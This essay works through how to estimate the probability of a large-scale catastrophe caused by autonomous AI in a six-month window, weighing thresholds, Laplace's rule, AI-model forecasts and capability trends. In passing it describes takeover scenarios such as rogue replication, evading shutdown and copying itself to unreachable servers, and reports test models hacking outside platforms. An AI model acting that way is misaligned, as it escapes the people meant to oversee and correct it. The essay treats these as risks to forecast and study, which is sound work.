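# Estimating the near-term probability of a large-scale catastrophe caused by autonomous AI

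## The question being asked and the terms it needs

The question is how likely AI systems, acting on their own, are to cause a large-scale catastrophe in the next six months, and the answer is a numerical probability. A *large-scale catastrophe* is an event that kills at least 100 million people or is equally bad. An *autonomous AI catastrophe* is one in which the AI systems pursue the harmful course themselves, as opposed to misuse, where people direct them to do harm. The *window* is the period the probability covers, in this case six months, with a start and an end date.

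Most public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are for a more loosely defined question. People in the AI industry give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but disagree on what doom means. Some mean human extinction, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates Scribner collected range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such estimates often have no end date, so it is hard to tell how far these people disagree about AI and how far they are answering different questions.

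In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) dismisses the whole practice of estimating p(doom), calling it "a hunch with a percent sign", with no agreed method behind it and no data for a method to use. This seems largely fair as a description of p(doom). It applies less to a narrow question about the next six months, because some of the inputs, such as what today's systems can do, can be measured. But the question does have to be narrow. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, dealt with vague experts by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. A warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" can't be tested this way, because it defines neither the crisis nor "soon". An estimate for AI catastrophe has to specify how much harm counts, what must have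 caused it, and by when it must happen.

### How much harm counts

Short of extinction, the highest threshold in common use is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, used this threshold. Lower ones include 100 million deaths, which is more than most estimates of the death toll of the Second World War, and one million deaths, which Covid-19 passed within a year. A threshold of 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage also covers much smaller disasters. A single plane crash can kill 50 people, and Hurricane Katrina caused at least 100 billion dollars of damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Some projects use several thresholds, such as the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which Harford describes. Its questions range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds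 to the loss of 10% of the world's population.

Lowering the bar can only raise the probability, since every event that kills 100 million people also kills one million. How much it rises depends on how quickly the chance thins out as death tolls grow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a toll $D$ above $x$ follows a power law:

$$P(D > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, raising the threshold from one million deaths to 100 million divides the probability by 100. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it divides the probability by 10. There is no particular reason to use either value for autonomous AI, and a smooth curve may not fit at all. Industrial accidents plausibly become less likely in this smooth way as the death toll rises. But an AI system that had already overpowered human resistance might have no reason to stop at a million deaths, and for that kind of event the probabilities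 of passing 100 million and 800 million deaths would be similar. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for estimates that combine ordinary damage with the extreme cases.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which participants see the group's answers and reasons after each round and may revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered between September and November 2025. For each risk they claimed to know about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Under "business as usual", meaning no additional AI-specific safeguards, they put on average at least 10% on the catastrophic level for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

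The experts' one-in-five estimate covers more than mass death. The top level of harm included more than a million deaths, *or* more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, *or* intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An outcome had to meet only one of these criteria to count. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten areas of harm that the study's scale covered. Only one is physical harm, and the others include property damage, privacy and toxic content. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and it is much easier to imagine that risk costing 100 billion dollars than killing a million people.

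Saeri and colleagues first set the financial bar at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. They warn that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as money, and that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. For example, authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that small changes in the scale's wording could move a risk across the 10% line. Readers also cannot add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance that at least one turns catastrophic, because the outcomes are probably correlated, and the team never asked for that combined chance.

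The same study cites forecasting tournaments that used a bar of 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study's own estimates were higher partly because its bar was lower. The choice of panel may also have raised them, since some members had nominated themselves and all of them rated only their own fields, where they may worry more than others do. If the experts were consistent, the probability they gave for each risk is an upper limit on their probability that it would cause 100 million deaths. The study provides no lower limit for that threshold.

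### What must have caused it

The question covers only catastrophes that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, for example by disabling the people who would shut it down because they stand in the way of some aim it has. It excludes misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen, and accidents, such as a control system misreading a sensor and blacking out a continent, even if the death toll is the same.

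Published estimates seldom separate the three. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%) covers people who use AI as a weapon, but "dangerous capabilities", the category with the highest figure, covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both. Their separate category for AI misalignment, in which systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, comes closest to autonomous action. The experts gave it a 9% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. This is eight points lower than under business as usual, which implies about 17% without the precautions. Both figures use the lenient definition of catastrophe.

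Real incidents can also be hard to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while OpenAI was testing the model in an isolated environment. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, recounts the case and adds that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. The OpenAI case can accurately be described as both an accident, because the isolation failed, and autonomous action, because the model attacked an outside company. An estimator therefore needs a rule for choosing between the two labels. One workable rule is to count an event as autonomous if no person intended the harm and the system took unrequested steps towards the harmful result, however careless the people around it were. The label "accident" then covers only plain malfunction.

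Applying the rule after a catastrophe on this scale could be difficult. Governments and scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19, years after the outbreak and with their laboratories and archives intact. After 100 million deaths, the records might be gone, the surviving governments might blame one another, and a capable AI system might have hidden its role. A forecasting contest can name a judge in advance, while someone making a private estimate can simply estimate the probability that a competent investigator with all the evidence would conclude that the event met the rule. Such an estimate has a clear meaning, though no one may ever be able to score it.

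There is also a difference between a catastrophe that involves AI and one that would not have happened without it. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the Delphi results on an online forum, where commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI may not have increased the risks but only become associated with them, as companies and governments build it into practically everything. The study cannot settle this because it asked only about AI. The point applies less to autonomous catastrophes, where the AI system by definition pursues the harm, though even there a war or an epidemic already under way might cause many of the deaths.

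### By when

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces both posts. Coxon gave no probability, and his statement covers the period to around 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to September 2036.

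News coverage soon merged Coxon's claim with Hubinger's. VandeHei and Allen began by writing that the researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) attributed a warning of everyone's death before the end of the decade to all three Anthropic researchers VandeHei and Allen had quoted. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reported that current staff agreed with Coxon's "end of the decade", which is defensible because Hubinger did call Coxon correct. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributed both to Coxon, although the article itself gave Hubinger's window correctly. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later restated it as a greater than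 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Maxwell's headline kept the ten-year window but omitted "greater than".

To see what the slip does to the number, one needs the *hazard rate*: the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A new car has a low hazard of breaking down in any given month, and an old one has a high hazard. Knowing that a car has an even chance of breaking down at some point in ten years does not tell its owner much about next month. If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the probability of the event within a window of length $T$ is

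$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

For small probabilities, this is nearly the same as adding up the hazard over the window. The table shows two ways to spread a total probability of exactly 10% across the ten years from September 2026. Both are illustrations, and Hubinger hasn't endorsed either.

| Hazard rate | First six months | To the end of 2030 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.53% | 4.4% | 10% |
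| Doubling every year | 0.004% | 0.2% | 10% |

So the same ten-year probability can go with six-month probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. If the hazard rate is constant, it has to be more than twice as high to give a 10% probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 as to give a 10% probability by September 2036.

In a follow-up post, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's current Claude models pose low risk. He feared superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, emerging from systems that improve themselves, and he thought such self-improvement was arriving faster than expected. According to the BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he also rated the risk from existing models "low". He is describing a risk that is small now and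 rises later, so spreading his ten-year probability evenly over twenty half-years would overstate the risk in the first. He did not say how steeply the risk rises. If most of it fell in 2029 and 2030, his probability for the end of 2030 could be close to his probability for the decade, and the journalists who shortened the window would have been roughly right by luck. "Low" is also imprecise, since some people would use it for a 0.5% chance of extinction in six months that others would consider an emergency.

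His event is also stricter than the one in question here. He spoke of AI killing all humans, so his probability for at least 100 million deaths should be at least as high. The Delphi figures err the other way because they use a looser bar and combine different causes. Converting their 21.5% into a constant hazard over ten half-years gives about 2.4% for each, but that number has the same two problems and also depends on the assumption that the hazard is constant.

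A last difficulty with forecast windows is that harm can start inside one and finish outside it. Suppose the window is the six months from December 2026, and in April 2027 an AI system copies itself onto servers that nobody can find or switch off, leading to deaths in 2029. A forecast that counts deaths inside the window would record no catastrophe, while one that counts the permanent loss of control would record a catastrophe. For anyone deciding whether to halt a training run, the loss of control in April 2027 is the event that matters.

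Deaths are easier to observe than a point of no return, which people may recognise only years later, if at all. Counting deaths also fits the plain meaning of causing a catastrophe in the next six months. But the words "or is as bad" partly allow another reading, because someone who considers permanent loss of control as bad as 100 million deaths could count it on the day it happens. The two readings can give quite different answers over a short window, since a system might have time to escape control but not to kill that many people. Anyone giving an estimate should state which reading they use, and how they treat deaths inside the window that result from control lost before December 2026.

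### Terms for the argument

Once the question is fixed, an estimator can start with the *base rate*, which is how often comparable events have happened. Insurers price home fire insurance this way. No autonomous AI catastrophe has happened, so the estimate depends mostly on which events the estimator treats as comparable.

Another approach starts from what AI systems can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability below which an AI system is judged unable to cause a given harm. Similarly, an observer who is sure that a person cannot pick locks can rule out a burglary by that method without knowing the person's intentions. The inference covers only the routes the observer has considered, since the same person might find an open window.

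A widely used measure of an AI system's ability is its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. A system with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The system may need only minutes for them, and the figure does not mean that it can run unattended for eight hours. The *doubling time* is how long the best systems' time horizon takes to double. If it were four months, for example, an eight-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours in eight months.

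When neither history nor measurement settles the probability, estimators ask people. *Elicitation* means asking people or models for probabilities. The wording of the question, the answer scale, and whether participants see one another's answers can all change the result. The people asked often include *superforecasters*, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. We don't yet know whether that skill carries over to events without precedent.

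*Argument error* is the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is flawed in its theory, model or calculation. A household budget can show a surplus to the penny and still be wrong because one spreadsheet formula skips a row. Similarly, a probability estimate as specific as one in a million can be wrong because of a flaw in the argument behind it.

*Unknown unknowns* are routes to the event, or facts bearing on it, that the estimator has not thought of and so has not modelled. For example, a homeowner may soundly estimate the probabilities of fire, flood and burglary, but lose the house to a sinkhole, a risk they never considered. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

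## A first number from past events and long-range forecasts

An estimator can get a starting number without studying any AI system, either from the historical record or by scaling an existing long-range forecast down to six months. Both methods take only a line or two of arithmetic, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions.

### A record with no events in it

No autonomous AI catastrophe has happened, so dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a probability of zero. That is too confident, since the same method would have ruled out every disaster in history until the first time it struck. The usual way round this is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Laplace assumed that the unknown probability of the event in each period was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and then updated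 on the record. After $n$ periods without the event, the chance that the next period is quiet comes out as $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the chance that the one after it is quiet too as $(n+2)/(n+3)$, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for $m$ periods, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one event in that time is

$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If the relevant record is the last three years, then $n = 3$ and $m = 1$, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1/5, or 20%. If we instead count those years as 36 months without a catastrophe, the chance over the next 12 months is 12/49, or about 24%, although the evidence is the same.

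*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) traces this kind of discrepancy to the *prior*, the probability assumed before any data come in. Counting in years means assuming a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, while counting in months means assuming a 50% chance in the first month, which implies 92% for the first year. The paper recommends a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After a time $T$ without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next stretch $t$ is $t/(T+t)$. Three years without a catastrophe then give 25% for the next year and 14% for the next six months.

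This fixes the inconsistency, but 14% is still not a sensible estimate of the risk. Three years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence. If the true risk were 20% a year, there would be a 51% chance of seeing no catastrophe in three years. At 1% a year the chance would be 97%, and at 0.01% a year it would be 99.97%. The record is therefore slight evidence against very high risks but barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.01%, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The calculation also uses no information about AI, and would give the same probability for any other event that had not happened in three years.

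Laplace's prior is a poor one for rare events. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* points out that it treats a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed and few succeed almost exactly 34.56% of the time. After three years without a catastrophe, someone who applies the rule yearly should still be 99.96% sure that the annual risk is above one in 10,000. The estimate would fall to that level only after about 10,000 such years. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains, the rule suits only someone with no reason to think one rate more likely than another, and anyone who knows some physics has such a reason in Laplace's own example, the sunrise. Someone estimating the risk from AI also has at least one such reason, because new products rarely kill 100 million people.

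The estimate also depends on the starting date. If the record begins with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, it contains 70 years without such a catastrophe, and the yearly rule gives 1.4%. It seems right to exclude the early years, since no program from 1956 could have hurt anybody. But that requires a judgment about capabilities, which the estimator hoped to postpone by using a base rate.

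The same objection also means the rule can be too reassuring, because each quiet year lowers the estimate as if all years were alike. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion of the rule's use in AI forecasting, includes the objection that technology improves, so later years are not repeats of earlier ones. We can learn little about the systems of 2027 from systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe in 2024. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and think it makes catastrophic harm from AI even harder to estimate.

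A more careful approach replaces Laplace's 50% with a chosen probability for the first period. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a report that did this for a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), choosing the value using common sense and comparable technologies. In the simplest version, a first-year probability of $p$ becomes $1/(n + 1/p)$ after $n$ years without the event. If $p$ is 1%, three such years reduce it to 0.97%. If $p$ is 0.01%, they reduce it to 0.009997%. The estimate barely changes, which is reasonable because three years is little evidence, but it therefore depends almost entirely on the starting probability, which has to come from another source.

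### Wider classes of events

One place to look is a *reference class*, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. In 2024 seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of a list of causes would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the following ten. Some of their results were:

| Cause | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
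| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | none given |

The pandemic row shows how a base rate works when there are past events to count. The forecasters counted four pandemics of this size in the past hundred years: Covid-19, HIV/AIDS, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or 33.5%. They then made debatable adjustments for factors the count leaves out, such as better treatments, which lower the risk, and public resistance to lockdowns, which raises it. Their combined estimate was 22%.

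Even with a historical record, the choice of reference class can change the estimate a lot. For volcanoes, Samotsvety first guessed that between three and ten eruptions of the last 2,000 years would kill a million people if they happened today, which implies 1.5% to 5% per decade. An estimate based on how often eruptions of a given size occur and how rarely they strike near a large city was 0.09% to 0.48%.

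The AI row is based on forecasts rather than a count of past events. The six forecasters who answered gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The 10% in the table is the geometric mean of their odds, which gives less weight to the high answers than the ordinary mean of 17%. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which comes to 40% overall. Of those 40 points, 12 came from scenarios without superintelligence, such as AI-powered war or misuse. Another forecaster admitted going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%.

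The row is therefore too broad to serve as a starting number for autonomous catastrophe, and it uses a much lower threshold. Events also count in every row they belong to, so an AI-designed weapon that people used in a world war would count three times. Spreading the 10% evenly over the decade gives 0.53% for six months. The two illustrative power laws for death tolls from the previous section would reduce this to 0.05% or 0.005% for 100 million deaths, though they may not fit an AI takeover.

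In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes that fit superhuman AI itself, including past inventions that had seemed threatening, other alleged threats to human survival, newly dominant species, incidents involving current AI systems, and defective products. The resulting probabilities that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ran from one in 10,000 to one in six. Much of the spread comes from the choice of reference class. If AI resembles asteroids, supernovae and other suggested causes of extinction, the average risk over fifty years is about 0.005%. If it resembles an invention that seemed threatening, the average is 3.9%. If it resembles the arrival of a more intelligent species, the average is 6.7%, which reflects what humans did to mammoths and other large animals.

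The figure for inventions has the same problem as Laplace's rule. No invention has driven humanity extinct, so Freitas-Groff had to start from a prior here too, and acknowledges that the result depends heavily on it.

Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side offers its favourite comparisons and the two end up in the argument they would have had anyway. Freitas-Groff concedes some of this but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence. Someone who estimates 5% but does not think AI resembles a new species, for instance, needs to explain what else supports that number. But these classes are little help in choosing a number for six months, because they concern superhuman AI over decades, and the six-month estimate depends largely on whether such a system will exist by June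 2027.

### Cutting a long-range forecast down to size

The alternative to a base rate is to borrow a forecast for a longer period and convert it. If the hazard rate is constant, a probability $P$ over a long period $T$ corresponds, over a shorter period $t$, to

$$p = 1 - (1-P)^{t/T}$$

For small probabilities, this conversion is close to division, so 1% over ten years is about 0.1% a year. It is sensible for asteroids, which are as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2030. It overstates the near-term risk when the danger depends on abilities that are still developing, as with Hubinger's ten-year estimate. For example, a newborn baby has a fair chance of crashing a car at some point in an eighty-year life, but spreading that chance evenly would wrongly assign some of it to the first six months.

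AIRO, a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, shows how large this error can be because it covers several periods. Its launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives these probabilities, dated 10 September 2026, for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity and has AI as its proximate cause. The last two columns are calculated from those probabilities.

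| Forecast period | Probability | Six-month figure if spread evenly | Average hazard per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.055% | 0.14% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 0.13% | 0.29% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 0.09% | 0.14% |

Dividing the 2030 forecast of 0.47% by the 4.3 years it covers gives about 0.11% a year, roughly ten times the models' own figure for the first year. The same calculation with the 2050 forecast gives a probability for the next six months that is 25 times the models' own figure.

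The two nearest forecasts are consistent only if the hazard rises steeply. If it grows by the same factor every year, that factor has to be about 2.8, which means doubling roughly every eight months. The hazard would then reach about 0.5% a year by the end of 2030. That is above the average of 0.29% for the following twenty years, so the growth would have to stop or reverse around then. A fall in the second half of the century could make sense, because a world that reaches 2050 without an AI catastrophe may well have learned how to prevent one.

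Part of the steep rise in the models' forecasts is probably unrelated to how fast AI is becoming dangerous. AIRO also has forecasts for a catastrophe of the same size from *any* cause, which are 0.04% within 12 months and 1.1% by the end of 2030. Subtracting the AI medians, which is inexact but good enough here, leaves roughly 0.03% and 0.63% for everything else, chiefly wars and pandemics. Spread evenly, the 0.63% comes to about 0.15% a year, five times the figure for the first year, yet there is no obvious reason for nuclear war or a natural pandemic to become five times as likely after September 2027.

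Delay might explain some of it, because it is hard for a war or pandemic to start and kill 800 million people within a year. The models may also tend to give smaller probabilities whenever a question has a near deadline. Rounding adds uncertainty, because 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. If whatever lowers the first-year figure for wars and pandemics lowers the AI figure just as much, growing capabilities account for only about a factor of two out of the eleven.

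### Where AIRO's numbers come from

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts every week from the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Only one model per family may take part. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO's headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

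The median of the four models' forecasts for 2050 was 6%, which barely reflects the lowest forecast, 1.5% from Opus 5. The highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. Because the median of four numbers is midway between the middle two, the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. The agreement among the three higher forecasts may not mean much either, since two companies make all four models and the models can read the same web pages.

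The models also predict how capable AI will be in six months, then revise their risk forecasts assuming that progress beats or misses that prediction. In September, their median forecast for the top ECI score on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model also assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being reached or exceeded. Under that assumption, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

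Such surprises may occur more than one time in four. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. If AI forecasters also underestimate progress, AIRO's central numbers are somewhat low. Still, a factor of 1.42 is small compared with the factor of eleven between the even rate and the 12-month figure. It also applies to the 2030 forecast, and the effect over the next six months could be larger or smaller.

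The case for taking these numbers seriously is that AI models have become good forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But these contests use questions that resolve soon enough to score, and nobody can check a probability of 0.01% that way.

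The models' estimates may also not be independent of human ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, with no end date and no web access. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the same share of human AI researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

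AIRO's questions are much more precise, and its models do research before answering. But that research can turn up other people's forecasts, including the institute's own. The institute's expert panel had already put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at about 0.3%, not far from AIRO's 0.47%. The two estimates could be close because both are right, or because the models found the panel's estimate.

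### A starting number for December 2026

AIRO also collects six-month forecasts from its models, but the shortest forecast in the launch announcement covers 12 months. Halving that forecast of 0.01% gives 0.005%, or one in 20,000, for six months. The steep growth path described above gives almost the same answer, 0.0047%, because the six months from December 2026 fall in the middle of AIRO's first year. An illustrative starting number is therefore 0.005%.

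Two differences between the questions affect the estimate in opposite directions. Lowering AIRO's threshold from about 800 million deaths to 100 million could multiply the probability by as much as eight under the steeper of the two illustrative power laws, or barely change it if the main danger is a takeover. AI can also be the "proximate cause" of a catastrophe that people used it to bring about, so excluding misuse would lower the probability by an unknown amount. An estimator who suspects that the models give probabilities that are too low for near deadlines could instead spread the 2030 forecast evenly over time, which gives a starting point of 0.055%.

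## The argument from missing capabilities

The starting number of 0.005% comes from AI forecasters who publish only short rationales. An estimator can instead argue that, within the window, no AI system will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic (2025) quantified this argument in *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term?* for almost the same question, over a six-month window that began in 2025.

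### From two hours to a work-year

Jurkovic measures ability by time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, 170 of them in late 2025, and fits a logistic curve to AI agents' results on the same tasks. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

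where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off on longer tasks.

Jurkovic thinks that causing a catastrophe would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour, but cautiously assumes only one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and concludes that an AI system would need a time horizon at least that long. The best systems of the time had a horizon of about two hours, so it would have to grow by a factor of about 1,000, or ten doublings ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). At one doubling every half-year, that would take five years. Reaching it in six months would require progress ten times as fast, with a doubling about every two and a half weeks.

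The half-year doubling time is a reasonable middle value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024 to a doubling time closer to four months. Ten doublings take almost six years at the slower pace and a little over three at the faster one. Even at the faster pace, a two-hour time horizon would only have grown to just under six hours in six months.

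METR made a similar six-month argument in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It generated many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate, and assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally 60 days earlier. It projected each combination forward to April 2026, and the 97.5th percentile was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours. It judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either of two developments it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the other is *rogue replication*, in which AI systems obtain and keep the resources to run independently of people while evading shutdown.

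METR's calculation assumes that the trend holds, with no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power, though METR said it could not rule either out. Jurkovic tries to estimate the chance that progress departs from the trend enough to matter.

### Has progress ever jumped by five years?

One candidate is the transformer, the neural network design from 2017 behind today's language models. Jurkovic cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that transformers made training 10 to 50 times more efficient in its use of computing power. If efficiency triples each year, that gain equals 2.1 to 3.6 years of improvement. Jurkovic attributes only about a third of AI progress to better algorithms, and so counts the transformer as 9 to 15 months of overall progress.

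Dividing by three is right if the threefold annual growth is in algorithms alone, which seems to be the case. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a total algorithmic gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, which is almost exactly threefold a year. However, Jurkovic calls the growth "effective compute", a term that normally covers bigger computers as well as better algorithms. If the threefold rate includes both, the division is a mistake, and the transformer was worth two to three and a half years.

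The size of the efficiency gain is less certain. The same paper's median estimate for the transformer is 7.2-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Jurkovic's conversion turns the median into only seven months of overall progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a much larger gain because it finds that the transformer's advantage over the older design grows with computing power. At the scale of 2023 training runs, it estimates a 352-fold gain, which converts to about 21 months. Jurkovic also suspected that 9 to 15 months was too low, and guessed that without transformers the field would be more than a year behind.

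Jurkovic rounds the transformer's contribution to one year of progress and concludes that a system would need five such breakthroughs within six months to reach the threshold. If breakthroughs arrive independently, once a decade on average, the chance of five in six months is about one in 400 million. If each were worth 21 months of progress, three would be enough, and the chance would rise to about one in 50,000. Both probabilities are tiny, but the second is 8,000 times the first, so the calculation is very sensitive to the assumed size of a breakthrough.

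Jurkovic is right not to rely on breakthroughs being independent. They depend on the same money, computers and researchers, so one breakthrough is evidence that conditions favour more. It can also help produce the next if better AI systems do some of the research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design, which is another reason to distrust smooth trends. But the transformer took time to have its effect. GPT-2, an early large language model, came two years after the paper that introduced the transformer. To matter within six months, a breakthrough would have to spread through AI systems almost at once.

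The other candidate is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Jurkovic found no good estimate of how many years of progress it represented, but inferred at least five and possibly decades. AlphaFold therefore shows that a jump of the required size can happen in one narrow field, but being good at predicting protein shapes doesn't make a system any better at planning or hacking.

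### A breakthrough in coding

A narrow jump could still lead to a general one if the narrow field were programming. An AI system that suddenly became far better at writing software might take over AI research and produce several breakthroughs as big as the transformer in quick succession. Jurkovic thinks this is the main way a system could reach the threshold in time.

Jurkovic guesses that an AlphaFold-sized breakthrough has less than a 5% chance per year in any given field where a computer can check the answers and researchers are trying hard. Programming looks harder than protein folding, because companies had spent heavily on it for several years without such a jump. Jurkovic therefore puts the chance that AI research becomes automated within six months below 3%. Automation would also have to come early enough for the time horizon to double ten times within the six months. Jurkovic thinks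 progress would more likely speed up gradually, as people and AI systems worked out how to divide the labour, and some training runs take months. Jurkovic's estimate for reaching a one-year time horizon within six months is therefore under 2%.

The weakest step seems to be the inference from "no sudden jump in coding" to "no automated research". Coding ability could reach the necessary level through steady improvement, without a breakthrough comparable to AlphaFold. In late 2025 the measured horizon was low enough to make this unlikely within six months. The 3% estimate is therefore specific to that date, and an estimator working from a higher horizon could not reuse it.

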